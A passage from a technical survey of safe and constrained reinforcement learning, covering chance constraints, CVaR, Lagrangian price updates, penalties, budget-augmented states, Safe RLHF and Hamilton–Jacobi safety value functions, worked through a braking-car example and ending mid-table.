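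If the reward is discounted but the cost is not, reward late in a run counts for little while a failure still counts in full. The best policy may therefore change over time. Cordiano and colleagues handle this by adding the current value of γᵗ to the state.

Discounting stops mattering only when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so their expected discounted total is zero only if the probability of ever incurring a cost is zero. At that limit, the expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints all permit the same policies.

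### Optimising the probability directly

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, place the chance constraint between a strict and a loose limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the strict limit is 0.05 unsafe steps and the loose limit is 50. Every policy that meets the strict limit meets the chance constraint, by the union bound. Every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets the loose limit, because at most 5 percent of its episodes contain any unsafe steps, and those episodes have at most 1,000 each.

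The best returns follow the same order. If P̂ is the best return under the strict limit and P the best under the chance constraint, then

P̂ ≤ P ≤ P̂ + λδT/(T + 1).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict limit, which measures how quickly the best return grows as the limit on the share of unsafe steps is relaxed. The result shows that, if the agent can represent any policy, the chance constraint allows a best return at least as high as the strict limit does, and the difference is small when safety is easy to achieve. But the strict limit counts every unsafe step. With the first-entry cost, a CMDP reproduces the chance constraint exactly, so the best returns are equal.

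To train an agent on the chance constraint, Chen and colleagues derive the gradient of the probability of staying safe, which shows how a small change in the policy's parameters θ would affect it:

∇Pr(safe) = E[G · Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where G is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise. A safe run makes all of its actions more likely, and an unsafe run changes nothing. This is also the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of 1 paid at the end of each safe run. Its weakness is that an agent that rarely completes a safe run rarely learns anything about safety. A second version replaces G at each step with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from then on, provided that the run has been safe so far. The agent can then learn from the safe part of a run that later fails.

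In a simulated moon landing, the target was a 95 percent probability of staying below a speed limit throughout. Without a constraint, the lander did so in 84.3 percent of landings. Training with a cumulative constraint raised this to 89.0 percent, and the two versions of the new gradient reached 93.3 and 95.3 percent. Any policy that satisfied the strict average limit would have been safe at least 95 percent of the time, so the cumulative method either missed that limit or used a looser one. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from the choice of constraint and how much from how well the training worked.

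Chen and colleagues also report better results on two Safety Gym tasks, where robots drive to goals among hazards:

| Training | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Probabilistic constraint | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

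The gain in return is large for the car, but for the point robot it is much smaller than the spread between runs. The safety figures come from ten policies with five evaluations each. If each evaluation was one episode, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2 percent. Not all of the reported figures are, so they are probably shares of safe steps. A robot that is safe on 94 percent of steps could still fail in every episode.

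### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. For a level α of 0.1, it is the mean cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. In general,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes does not exceed. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the largest cost that can occur. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a risk-averse CMDP by limiting the CVaR of the total cost instead of its mean.

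The three measures rank policies differently. The table takes episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per violating step.

| Policy | Expected cost | Failure probability | CVaR at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 violating steps in every episode | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 1,000 violating steps in 2.5% of episodes | 25 | 0.025 | 250 |
| 10 violating steps in 2% of episodes | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1 violating step in 20% of episodes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

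A chance constraint favours the second policy because it ignores how long a failure lasts, whereas CVaR favours the first. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses value-at-risk, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 25 and a permitted probability of 10 percent, value-at-risk accepts both policies because it does not measure how far the cost exceeds the threshold.

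*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) equates the integral with the mean of all costs at or above F⁻¹(1 − α). This is correct for continuous costs, but not for the second policy. There, F⁻¹(0.9) is 0, so this mean includes every episode and equals 25, while the integral equals 250.

A CVaR limit still permits rare disasters. At α = 0.1, a limit of 25 allows 1,000 violating steps in one episode out of 400. If a failure either happens or does not, with probability p below α, its CVaR is p/α, so limiting CVaR is the same as using a chance constraint.

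Tail risk may also be hard to reduce. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint that were stricter or tail-aware on navigation tasks with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. Several methods succeeded in four locomotion tasks, where the constraint was a speed limit. On two of these tasks, a variant that penalised the mean cost did as well as one that penalised CVaR. A tail measure may therefore be more useful for checking a policy than for training it, although most of these results rest on three training runs per method.

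### When an average is the right limit

Expected-cost limits have a mathematical advantage. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a)c(s, a). Both are linear in ρ. The visit frequencies themselves must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)ρ(s, a),

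where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. This equation says that visits to a state come either from starting there or from moving there, and it is linear too. For finitely many states and actions, finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably.

Visit frequencies do not determine the probability of failure. The last two policies in the table above spend the same expected number of steps in the failure set, but one is ten times as likely to fail. Adding the flag to the state restores linearity by separating first visits from later ones, but it can require up to twice as many states.

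*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the linear view to design a training method. When the cost limit restricts the return, the best policy uses up the whole limit, so the method moves the policy's cost towards the limit from above or below. This makes sense for an energy budget, where unused energy is wasted. If the cost counts collisions, the designer should expect as many as the limit allows.

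Discomfort, like wear or delay, is a harm that adds up over time. Schmid and colleagues mention a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C. Under a chance constraint, one warm minute would count as a failure and any further warmth that summer would make no difference, while a limit on the expected number of warm hours reflects the discomfort that occupants feel.

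## Can a safety limit be moved into the reward or the state?

A designer can move a safety limit into the reward or the state, but only some ways of doing so leave the original problem unchanged. Solving the linear program for a CMDP requires every transition probability, which a learning agent usually does not have, and most training algorithms assume an ordinary MDP with a single reward to maximise. To use these algorithms, the designer has to remove the limit as a separate constraint, either by penalising harm in the reward or by recording it in the state.

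### A price on cost

Let R(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π, C(π) its expected discounted cost and L the cost limit. The Lagrangian method sets a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier, and maximises the Lagrangian

R(π) − λ(C(π) − L) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)] + λL.

Because λL is the same for every policy, the best policy for a fixed λ is the best policy of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc and no limit. This requires the same discount factor for reward and cost; otherwise, the weight on c would have to change during a run. Methods of this kind dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025).

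The designer still has to find the right nonnegative multiplier λ. Let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. For a policy within the limit, C(π) − L is zero or negative, so the multiplier cannot lower its score. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best return that the limit allows. The right multiplier minimizes D(λ), and any difference between that minimum and the best permitted return is the duality gap.

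For the car at (3, 3) with a limit of 0.09, braking scores 2.9 + 0.09λ and holding speed scores 3 − 0.9λ + 0.09λ. D(λ) falls until the two scores are equal at λ = 1/9, then rises. Its minimum is 2.91, which is also the return of the best permitted policy, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this is true in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The second requirement, called Slater's condition, fails when the limit is zero, because costs are never negative.

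The proof averages the visit frequencies of two policies, because averaging their action probabilities does not generally average their returns. Suppose π₁ is the best policy for a limit L₁ and π₂ is the best for L₂. Some policy has visit frequencies halfway between theirs, and since return and cost are linear in these frequencies, its return and cost are halfway between too. The best return, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve, which never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Some straight line touches this curve at the chosen limit and stays on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the right penalty per unit of cost. For the car, the curve is the straight line 2.9 + L/9 for limits up to 0.9.

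The theorem assumes the agent can represent any policy. A neural network may represent each one only approximately, with an error of up to ε in the action probabilities. Paternain and colleagues show that the smallest D(λ) then falls short of the best return by at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). They also warn that commonly used networks often output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution. Such a network cannot represent the policy of a driver who brakes hard or accelerates hard but never does anything in between.

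A gap can also appear when the designer does not know the transition probabilities and optimizes for the worst case over a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a positive gap that disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### The right price does not pick the right policy

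Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost both equal p. The best policy therefore takes each action half the time.

With a price on cost, the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe action is worth 0.

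| Price λ | Best policy at this price | Average cost | D(λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | always risky | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | every policy ties | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | always safe | 0 | 0.75 |

The duality gap is zero, since D(1) equals the best permitted reward of 0.5. But no Lagrange multiplier makes the equal mix the only optimal policy. Any multiplier below 1 leads to a policy with twice the permitted cost, any multiplier above 1 leads to one that earns no reward, and at exactly 1 the equal mix ties with both of these policies.

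In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that choosing the right penalty weight λ is enough to replace a constraint. The argument against it applies to every reward function, including those not of the form r − λc. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. So if every optimal policy of a CMDP randomises, any reward on the same states and actions that makes those policies optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal.

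In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, but in a CMDP the best action in one state can depend on how often runs start in other states. Suppose that half of the car's runs start at (3, 3) and the other half start parked at the wall, where there is nothing to gain by moving. The parked runs add nothing to the average, so with an average limit of 0.09 the driver at (3, 3) may hold speed two times in ten instead of one.

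Little randomness is needed. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a CMDP with n limits always has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. With a single limit, one state is enough, although in the example above the action chosen in that state decides whether the cost is 0 or 1. Randomness can be hard to justify to customers or regulators, but requiring a deterministic policy in the example cuts the best reward from 0.5 to 0 if the agent has no memory. Even checking whether a memoryless deterministic policy can meet a set of limits is NP-hard. The proof converts a map into an MDP in which such a policy meets the limits only if it makes a round trip through every town exactly once, and finding such a trip is a well-known hard problem.

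Szepesvári connects this to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify exactly what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. The one-state example counts against the hypothesis only if the definition of the state is fixed. If the state also includes the agent's last action, the agent can alternate between the risky and safe actions, which meets the limit without randomness. A reward for alternating would then make this the optimal behavior.

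### Adjusting the price during training

Because the right price is unknown at first, training algorithms alternate between two updates:

θ ← θ + η∇[R(π) − λC(π)]

λ ← max(0, λ + ζ(C(π) − L)).

Here θ denotes the policy parameters, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and η and ζ are step sizes. The first update improves the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier. The second raises the multiplier if the policy is over its limit and lowers it if the policy is under.

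Suppose the agent with one state finds the exact best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, and the step size ζ is 0.6. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 per update until it reaches 1.2. The agent then switches to the safe action, the multiplier falls to 0.9, the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over this cycle is 0.5, as required, but each policy has a cost of either 1 or 0. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy either breaks the limit or earns nothing. Saving all the policies and picking one at random for each run would solve this, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider storing the whole sequence impractical.

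Szepesvári suggests updating the Lagrange multiplier quickly and the policy slowly. In a simulation of an equivalent problem, only the variable with the slower updates converged. When the multiplier is updated more slowly, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes, yet Szepesvári found that nearly all papers that update the two at different speeds do it this way. Updating the policy more slowly worked in the simulation, but convergence was slow and there is no complete proof.

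*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings with control theory. The Lagrange multiplier adds up past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. It therefore peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and it pushes the cost lower than necessary. Stooke and colleagues dampen the swings by adding a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing.

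The policy also takes time to respond when the constraint's Lagrange multiplier changes. After about 382,000 training runs in one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, the multiplier passed the level at which the policy should change, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, and the constraint violations grew with it.

The multiplier λ also affects how well the policy learns. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 and at 5. With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the cost above the limit. With λ = 5, 0.0003 worked better. A larger λ makes the gradient of r − λc change more sharply, so steps of the same size become riskier. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate as λ rises.

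Two papers focus on how the Lagrange multiplier is updated. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a control method that estimates unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. The standard update and that of Stooke and colleagues are both special cases of the resulting method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimates are perfect. Adding a quadratic term makes the multiplier vary continuously with the cost.

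When the multiplier λ responds continuously to the cost, the policy ends up slightly over its limit, as the one-state example shows. With a quadratic term κλ²/2, a policy whose cost c is above the limit of 0.5 gets λ = (c − 0.5)/κ. The agent mixes its actions only when λ = 1, so the cost settles at 0.5 + κ. The designer has to lower the limit to make up for this.

Improving how the Lagrange multiplier is updated does not change which quantity the safety limit constrains. Sootla and colleagues found that the update rule of Stooke and colleagues made training more stable but led to similar final performance, because the method limits only the expected cost with either update rule.

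### Fixed penalties for failure

A designer can also set a large, fixed penalty for failure. This is a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, so it cannot enforce a limit above zero. In the one-state example, a penalty of 100 makes the agent always choose the safe action and receive no reward. Fixed penalties are better suited to a limit of zero, where the agent must avoid failure altogether.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove when a finite penalty is enough to make the best policy safe. They assume that rewards are bounded, that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, and that runs start inside the safe set. They also assume that from any state outside this set, the system fails within T steps whatever actions it takes. Under these assumptions, there is a threshold p\* above which any penalty makes the best policy safe, and that policy achieves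 the highest return of any safe policy. A higher penalty does no harm in theory, since a safe policy never incurs it.

The proof makes every state outside the safe set less attractive than every state inside it. Outside, the penalty is certain and at most T steps away, so raising it lowers the value of these states without limit. This gives

p\* = [A(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (E − I)/γ − V] / γᵀ,

where A is the highest reward for a step taken outside the safe set, E the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, and I the lowest reward for a step that stays inside. V is the lowest return, over all starting states in the safe set, of the best safe policy.

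For the car with γ = 0.9, these values are A = 2, E = 3, I = 0, V = 0 and T = 2, which gives a threshold of about 10.8. The formula applies the penalty one step later than the car example does, and correcting for this lowers the threshold to about 9.7.

A much smaller penalty is enough for the car. From (3, 3), holding speed is worth 3 − 0.9p and braking is worth 2.9, so any penalty above 1/9 makes braking better. The starts that require the largest penalty are at a distance of 5. From (5, 3), one of these, a driver who holds speed and then brakes covers 3 cells, then 2, and crashes on the next step, for a value of 4.8 − 0.81p. The best safe driver covers 2, 2 and 1 cells, for a value of 4.61, so a penalty of about 0.235 is enough to make the safe drive better. The formula's threshold is about forty times higher because it combines the worst value of each term, even when no single state has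 all of them.

In most problems the smallest sufficient penalty is unknown. The formula requires the safe set, the longest possible delay before an unavoidable failure, and the returns of safe policies. A designer who knew the safe set could instead forbid every action that leaves it. The delay T matters most because of the factor 1/γᵀ, which is about 38,000 when γ = 0.9 and T = 100.

The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of heights, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was for being exactly at the target and at rest, any positive penalty was enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect that reward on its way to failure. When the reward consisted only of deductions for high speed and thrust, the penalty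 had to be 136, because with smaller penalties some safe states had a lower value than some unsafe ones.

Choosing an enormous penalty to be certain can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising an unavoidable failure as early as possible. For the car, this would mean applying the penalty when it enters (2, 3) instead of when it crashes.

Another option is to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, as *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does in a planning method for automated driving. The multiplier is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite on the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. It would be infinite for the car at (2, 3). In practice, the method treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

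The proof does not cover systems with random disturbances. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to cases where some policy can stay safe against every disturbance. If no such policy exists, a penalty only determines how much risk is worthwhile. Suppose the car is parked one cell from the wall and its brakes slip once in a hundred attempts. Covering the last cell earns 1, but the car then has to brake at the wall, which adds an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 × p. The driver takes the risk if p is below about 110 and otherwise never moves the car.

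### Adding a budget or a price to the state

Adding the remaining budget to the state turns a limit on total cost into a constraint on the state. Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, does this and also changes the reward so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the Lagrange multiplier to the state instead. In the table, b is the remaining budget and c̄ is the average cost over the last T₀ steps.

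| | Sootla and colleagues | Calvo-Fullana and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New state | (s, b) | (s, λ) |
| Starting value | b = L | λ = 0 |
| Transition | b′ = (b − c)/γ at every step | λ′ = max(0, λ + η(c̄ − L)) every T₀ steps |
| Reward | r if b ≥ 0, otherwise −∞ | r − λ(c − L) |
| Meaning of L | largest total cost in any run | largest long-run average cost per step |

With the infinite penalty, any best policy with a finite value in the new MDP is also a best policy for the almost-sure limit. The same is not true for an expected-cost limit. For the car with L = 0.09, any crash would exceed the budget, so the driver must always brake and earns 2.9 instead of the 2.91 possible under the expected-cost limit.

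A computer cannot train with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace −∞ with −n. As n grows, the best achievable values approach those of the original problem, but there is no guarantee for any particular n. In tests on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that broke the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to new violations, probably for numerical reasons. As written, the penalty applies from the step after the budget runs out. The car never reaches that step because the crash ends the episode, so the designer has to check the new budget b′ instead.

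Including the budget in the state helps the policy even when the reward already has a penalty. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the double pendulum's state but kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports a similar result for an agent on a grid, which performed well while staying within its limit only when it had both the budget and the penalty. Including the budget also lets the designer change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with random budgets between 5 and 100, and it worked when they tested it with budgets of 40 and 80.

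Sootla and colleagues describe several of their trained policies as safe with probability one because none of the test runs exceeded the limit. They trained with five random seeds and tested on 100 runs. Even 500 runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6 percent. On a more complex navigation task, a few runs exceeded the limit.

The same kind of state can be used with other rewards. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with the change in a smooth function of the accumulated cost. These changes add up to the difference between the function's first and last values, so the penalties stay bounded and their total is easy to analyse, but they do not rule out every violation as the infinite penalty does.

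A larger state also takes more computation. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the agent also chooses the budgets for later states. Each step of dynamic programming then becomes as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag. The method rounds the budgets to keep the calculation manageable.

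Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method uses the swings in the Lagrange multiplier. During training, the agent learns an optimal policy for each fixed value of the multiplier. Updates to the multiplier begin only when the agent is deployed. In the one-state example with η = 0.6 and an update after every step, the agent starts with four risky actions, which raise the multiplier to 1.2, and then alternates between safe and risky actions. Its average cost and average reward both approach 0.5, although none of the policies it switches between is itself a solution.

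The multiplier λ records past costs. As long as it stays above zero, λ/η is the total cost in excess of the limit so far. In the example, this excess never goes above 2.

Under Slater's condition, and if the agent has learned an exact best policy for every price, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. The average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest possible difference between the cost of a step and the limit. In the example, this bound is 0.6 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.075. (The theorem also requires that the average cost over each period be an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost.)

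This guarantee does not cover short runs. A smaller η tightens the bound on lost reward but makes the penalty for risk adjust more slowly. With η = 0.06, the agent would take 34 risky actions before its first safe one. That may be acceptable for limiting energy use, but it would be a poor way to prevent collisions.

### Harmful answers as a cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the Lagrangian method to this training. It separates the choices into judgements of helpfulness and judgements of harmlessness. It trains a reward function on the helpfulness judgements and a cost function on the harmlessness judgements, then maximises the average reward while limiting the average cost. The weight on the cost changes during training, so developers do not have to fix the balance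 between helpfulness and harmlessness in advance.

The limit applies to an average over prompts and answers, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The cost is also a learned estimate, so a model that meets the limit may still produce more harm than estimated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

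Later work adds guarantees about training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing conversation as a discounted CMDP, does not fit a reward model first, and proves that its alternating updates converge. Methods of this type must try slightly altered policies to collect feedback, and these may also give people harmful answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to meet the harmlessness limits, and proves that its algorithm does this with high probability.

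## How do control theory's safe sets become value functions?

A value function can represent a safe set by assigning each state the smallest safety margin the system will reach from there if it acts as safely as possible. The states with a value of zero or more make up the safe set. A negative value means the system has failed or cannot avoid failing. An agent can estimate this function from experience, as it does value functions for ordinary rewards, so it can learn about control theory's strict kind of safety without knowing the equations of motion.

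### The smallest margin ahead

The calculation starts from a margin g(s), a number that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. For the braking car, the margin is the distance d to the wall. To give crashes a negative margin, we assume the car keeps moving after it hits the wall, so d = −1 means it is one cell past the wall.

The safety value V(s) is the largest value of

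min{g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), …}

that any policy can achieve from s₀ = s. An ordinary return is a sum, so a good step can make up for a bad one. In a minimum, it can't. A run with margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 has a sum of 14, and a run with a margin of 1 at all four steps has a sum of only 4. But the minimums are −1 and 1, and only the first run includes a crash.

Dynamic programming works for a minimum too. The smallest margin of a whole run is either the current margin or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is lower. The agent can't change the current margin, so the best it can do is move to the next state s′ with the highest safety value:

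V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

This is the safety Bellman equation. It has a minimum where the equation for an ordinary return, V(s) = max over actions of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)], has a plus sign. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety mechanisms for robots with different bodies, uses this form of the safety equation. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) measure how badly a constraint is violated instead of the margin, which swaps the minimum and the maximum.

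One way to solve the equation is to start with V₀ = g and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, Vₖ is the smallest margin over the next k steps if the driver acts as safely as possible.

| State (d, v) | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 2) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With one step of lookahead, (2, 3) still seems safe, because braking takes the car to (0, 2), at the wall but not past it. The crash shows up only in the second round. The predictive controllers that Yang and colleagues tested crashed for the same reason when their prediction horizons were too short.

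The general solution follows from the braking distance. Full braking from speed v covers v(v − 1)/2 cells and the car never moves backwards, so the smallest margin is the final one:

V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

This satisfies the equation. For a moving car, braking leads to (d − (v − 1), v − 1), whose value is d − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = d − v(v − 1)/2, and the other two actions lead to lower values. V is non-negative exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which is the car's safe set. V also measures how far short of the wall, or past it, the safest driver ends up. From (5, 2) that driver stops four cells short, and from (2, 3) one cell past.

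In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to a partial differential equation. Solving this equation, known as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, gives the largest safe set instead of a cautious estimate. But standard solvers need a grid over all the state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts their practical limit at about five continuous variables, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts it at six. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the value function from sampled transitions instead, and applied this to a simulated running robot with 18 state variables.

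### Discounting a minimum

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually start with a guess at the value function and repeatedly move it towards the right-hand side of a Bellman equation. With an ordinary discounted return, each full update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so every initial guess leads to the same solution.

The safety Bellman equation has no discount factor, and its update is not a contraction. The equation also has false solutions. For example, if d never falls below −100, setting V to −100 in every state satisfies the equation, because min{d, −100} = −100. An agent that starts with this guess will never correct it.

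Fisac and colleagues therefore changed the equation to

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

As with an ordinary return, γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. *λ-Reachability* (2026) also gives this interpretation. If the episode ends, only the current margin counts.

This update is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most e in every state, their maximums over actions also differ by at most e. Taking the minimum with g(s) cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which approaches the original safety value as γ approaches 1.

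For γ below 1, however, the solution can have the wrong sign. From the doomed state (2, 3), the safest driver passes through (0, 2) and ends up at d = −1, where the value is −1. Working backwards gives

V(0, 2) = (1 − γ) × 0 + γ × (−1) = −γ,

V(2, 3) = (1 − γ) × 2 + γ × (−γ) = 2(1 − γ) − γ².

With γ = 0.9, V(2, 3) is −0.61, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. With γ = 0.5, it is +0.75, which marks the state as safe even though a crash is unavoidable. The sign is correct only if γ is above √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

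The exact solution of the discounted equation can err only by classifying unsafe states as safe. Discounting gives extra weight to the current margin, which is never lower than the smallest margin from that point on, so it can only raise a state's value. Every safe state therefore keeps a value of at least zero, but so may some states from which failure is unavoidable.

The longer a system takes to reach an unavoidable failure, the closer γ has to be to 1 for the discounted value to be negative. Suppose the margin stays at 1 for k steps and then falls to −1 permanently. The discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which is negative only if γᵏ is above one half. γ therefore has to be above 0.966 for a failure 20 steps away, and above 0.993 for one 100 steps away. This matters for work such as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which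 uses a discounted equation for cars that may be about to crash.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount ad hoc. Other forms of discounting keep the correct sign. One is to multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ, which gives

V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over actions of V(s′)}.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign. The value of (2, 3) is now −γ², which is negative for every γ above 0. Ganai, Gao and Herbert describe an equation of this type in their survey. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a continuous-time version has a unique solution.

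The drawback is that the discounted margins of a safe run shrink towards zero, so over unlimited time every safe state has a value of 0. The function no longer shows how safe a state is, and a learned approximation that is even slightly too low makes a safe state's value negative, which is the wrong sign.

Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching safety. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run scores βᵏ, where β is the discount factor, if it reaches a base set after k steps without failing first, and 0 otherwise. If the base set consists of the parked states, (3, 3) has value β³ and (2, 3) has value 0 for any β. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues also combine reaching a target with avoiding failure. They prove that their discounted equation never accepts a state from which the system must fail, though it may reject states from which the system could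 succeed.

The safe set can also be defined with a sum instead of a minimum. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a policy's discounted sum of costs is zero exactly in the states from which it never violates the constraint. A margin adds information about near misses. Stopping one cell from the wall and stopping ten cells from it both give a crash count of zero, but their safety values differ by nine. The agent still has to experience a crash, or receive data about one, to learn that a crash is unavoidable from (0, 2).

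### Barrier functions

Always choosing the highest safety value is a poor way to drive. At (5, 2), braking leads to a value of 4 and holding speed to a value of 2, so the driver would brake even though both actions are safe. A control barrier function gives the driver more freedom by limiting only how fast the value may fall. In discrete time, h is a barrier function if, in every state with h(s) ≥ 0, some action satisfies

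h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this definition. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves by repeated substitution that such a condition keeps the system in the set. After k steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its initial value, so it never becomes negative.

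The car's safety value can serve as h. At (5, 2), h is 4, so h at the next state must be at least 0 if α = 1 and at least 3 if α = 0.25.

| Action at (5, 2) | Next state | h(s′) | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | (4, 1) | 4 | permitted | permitted |
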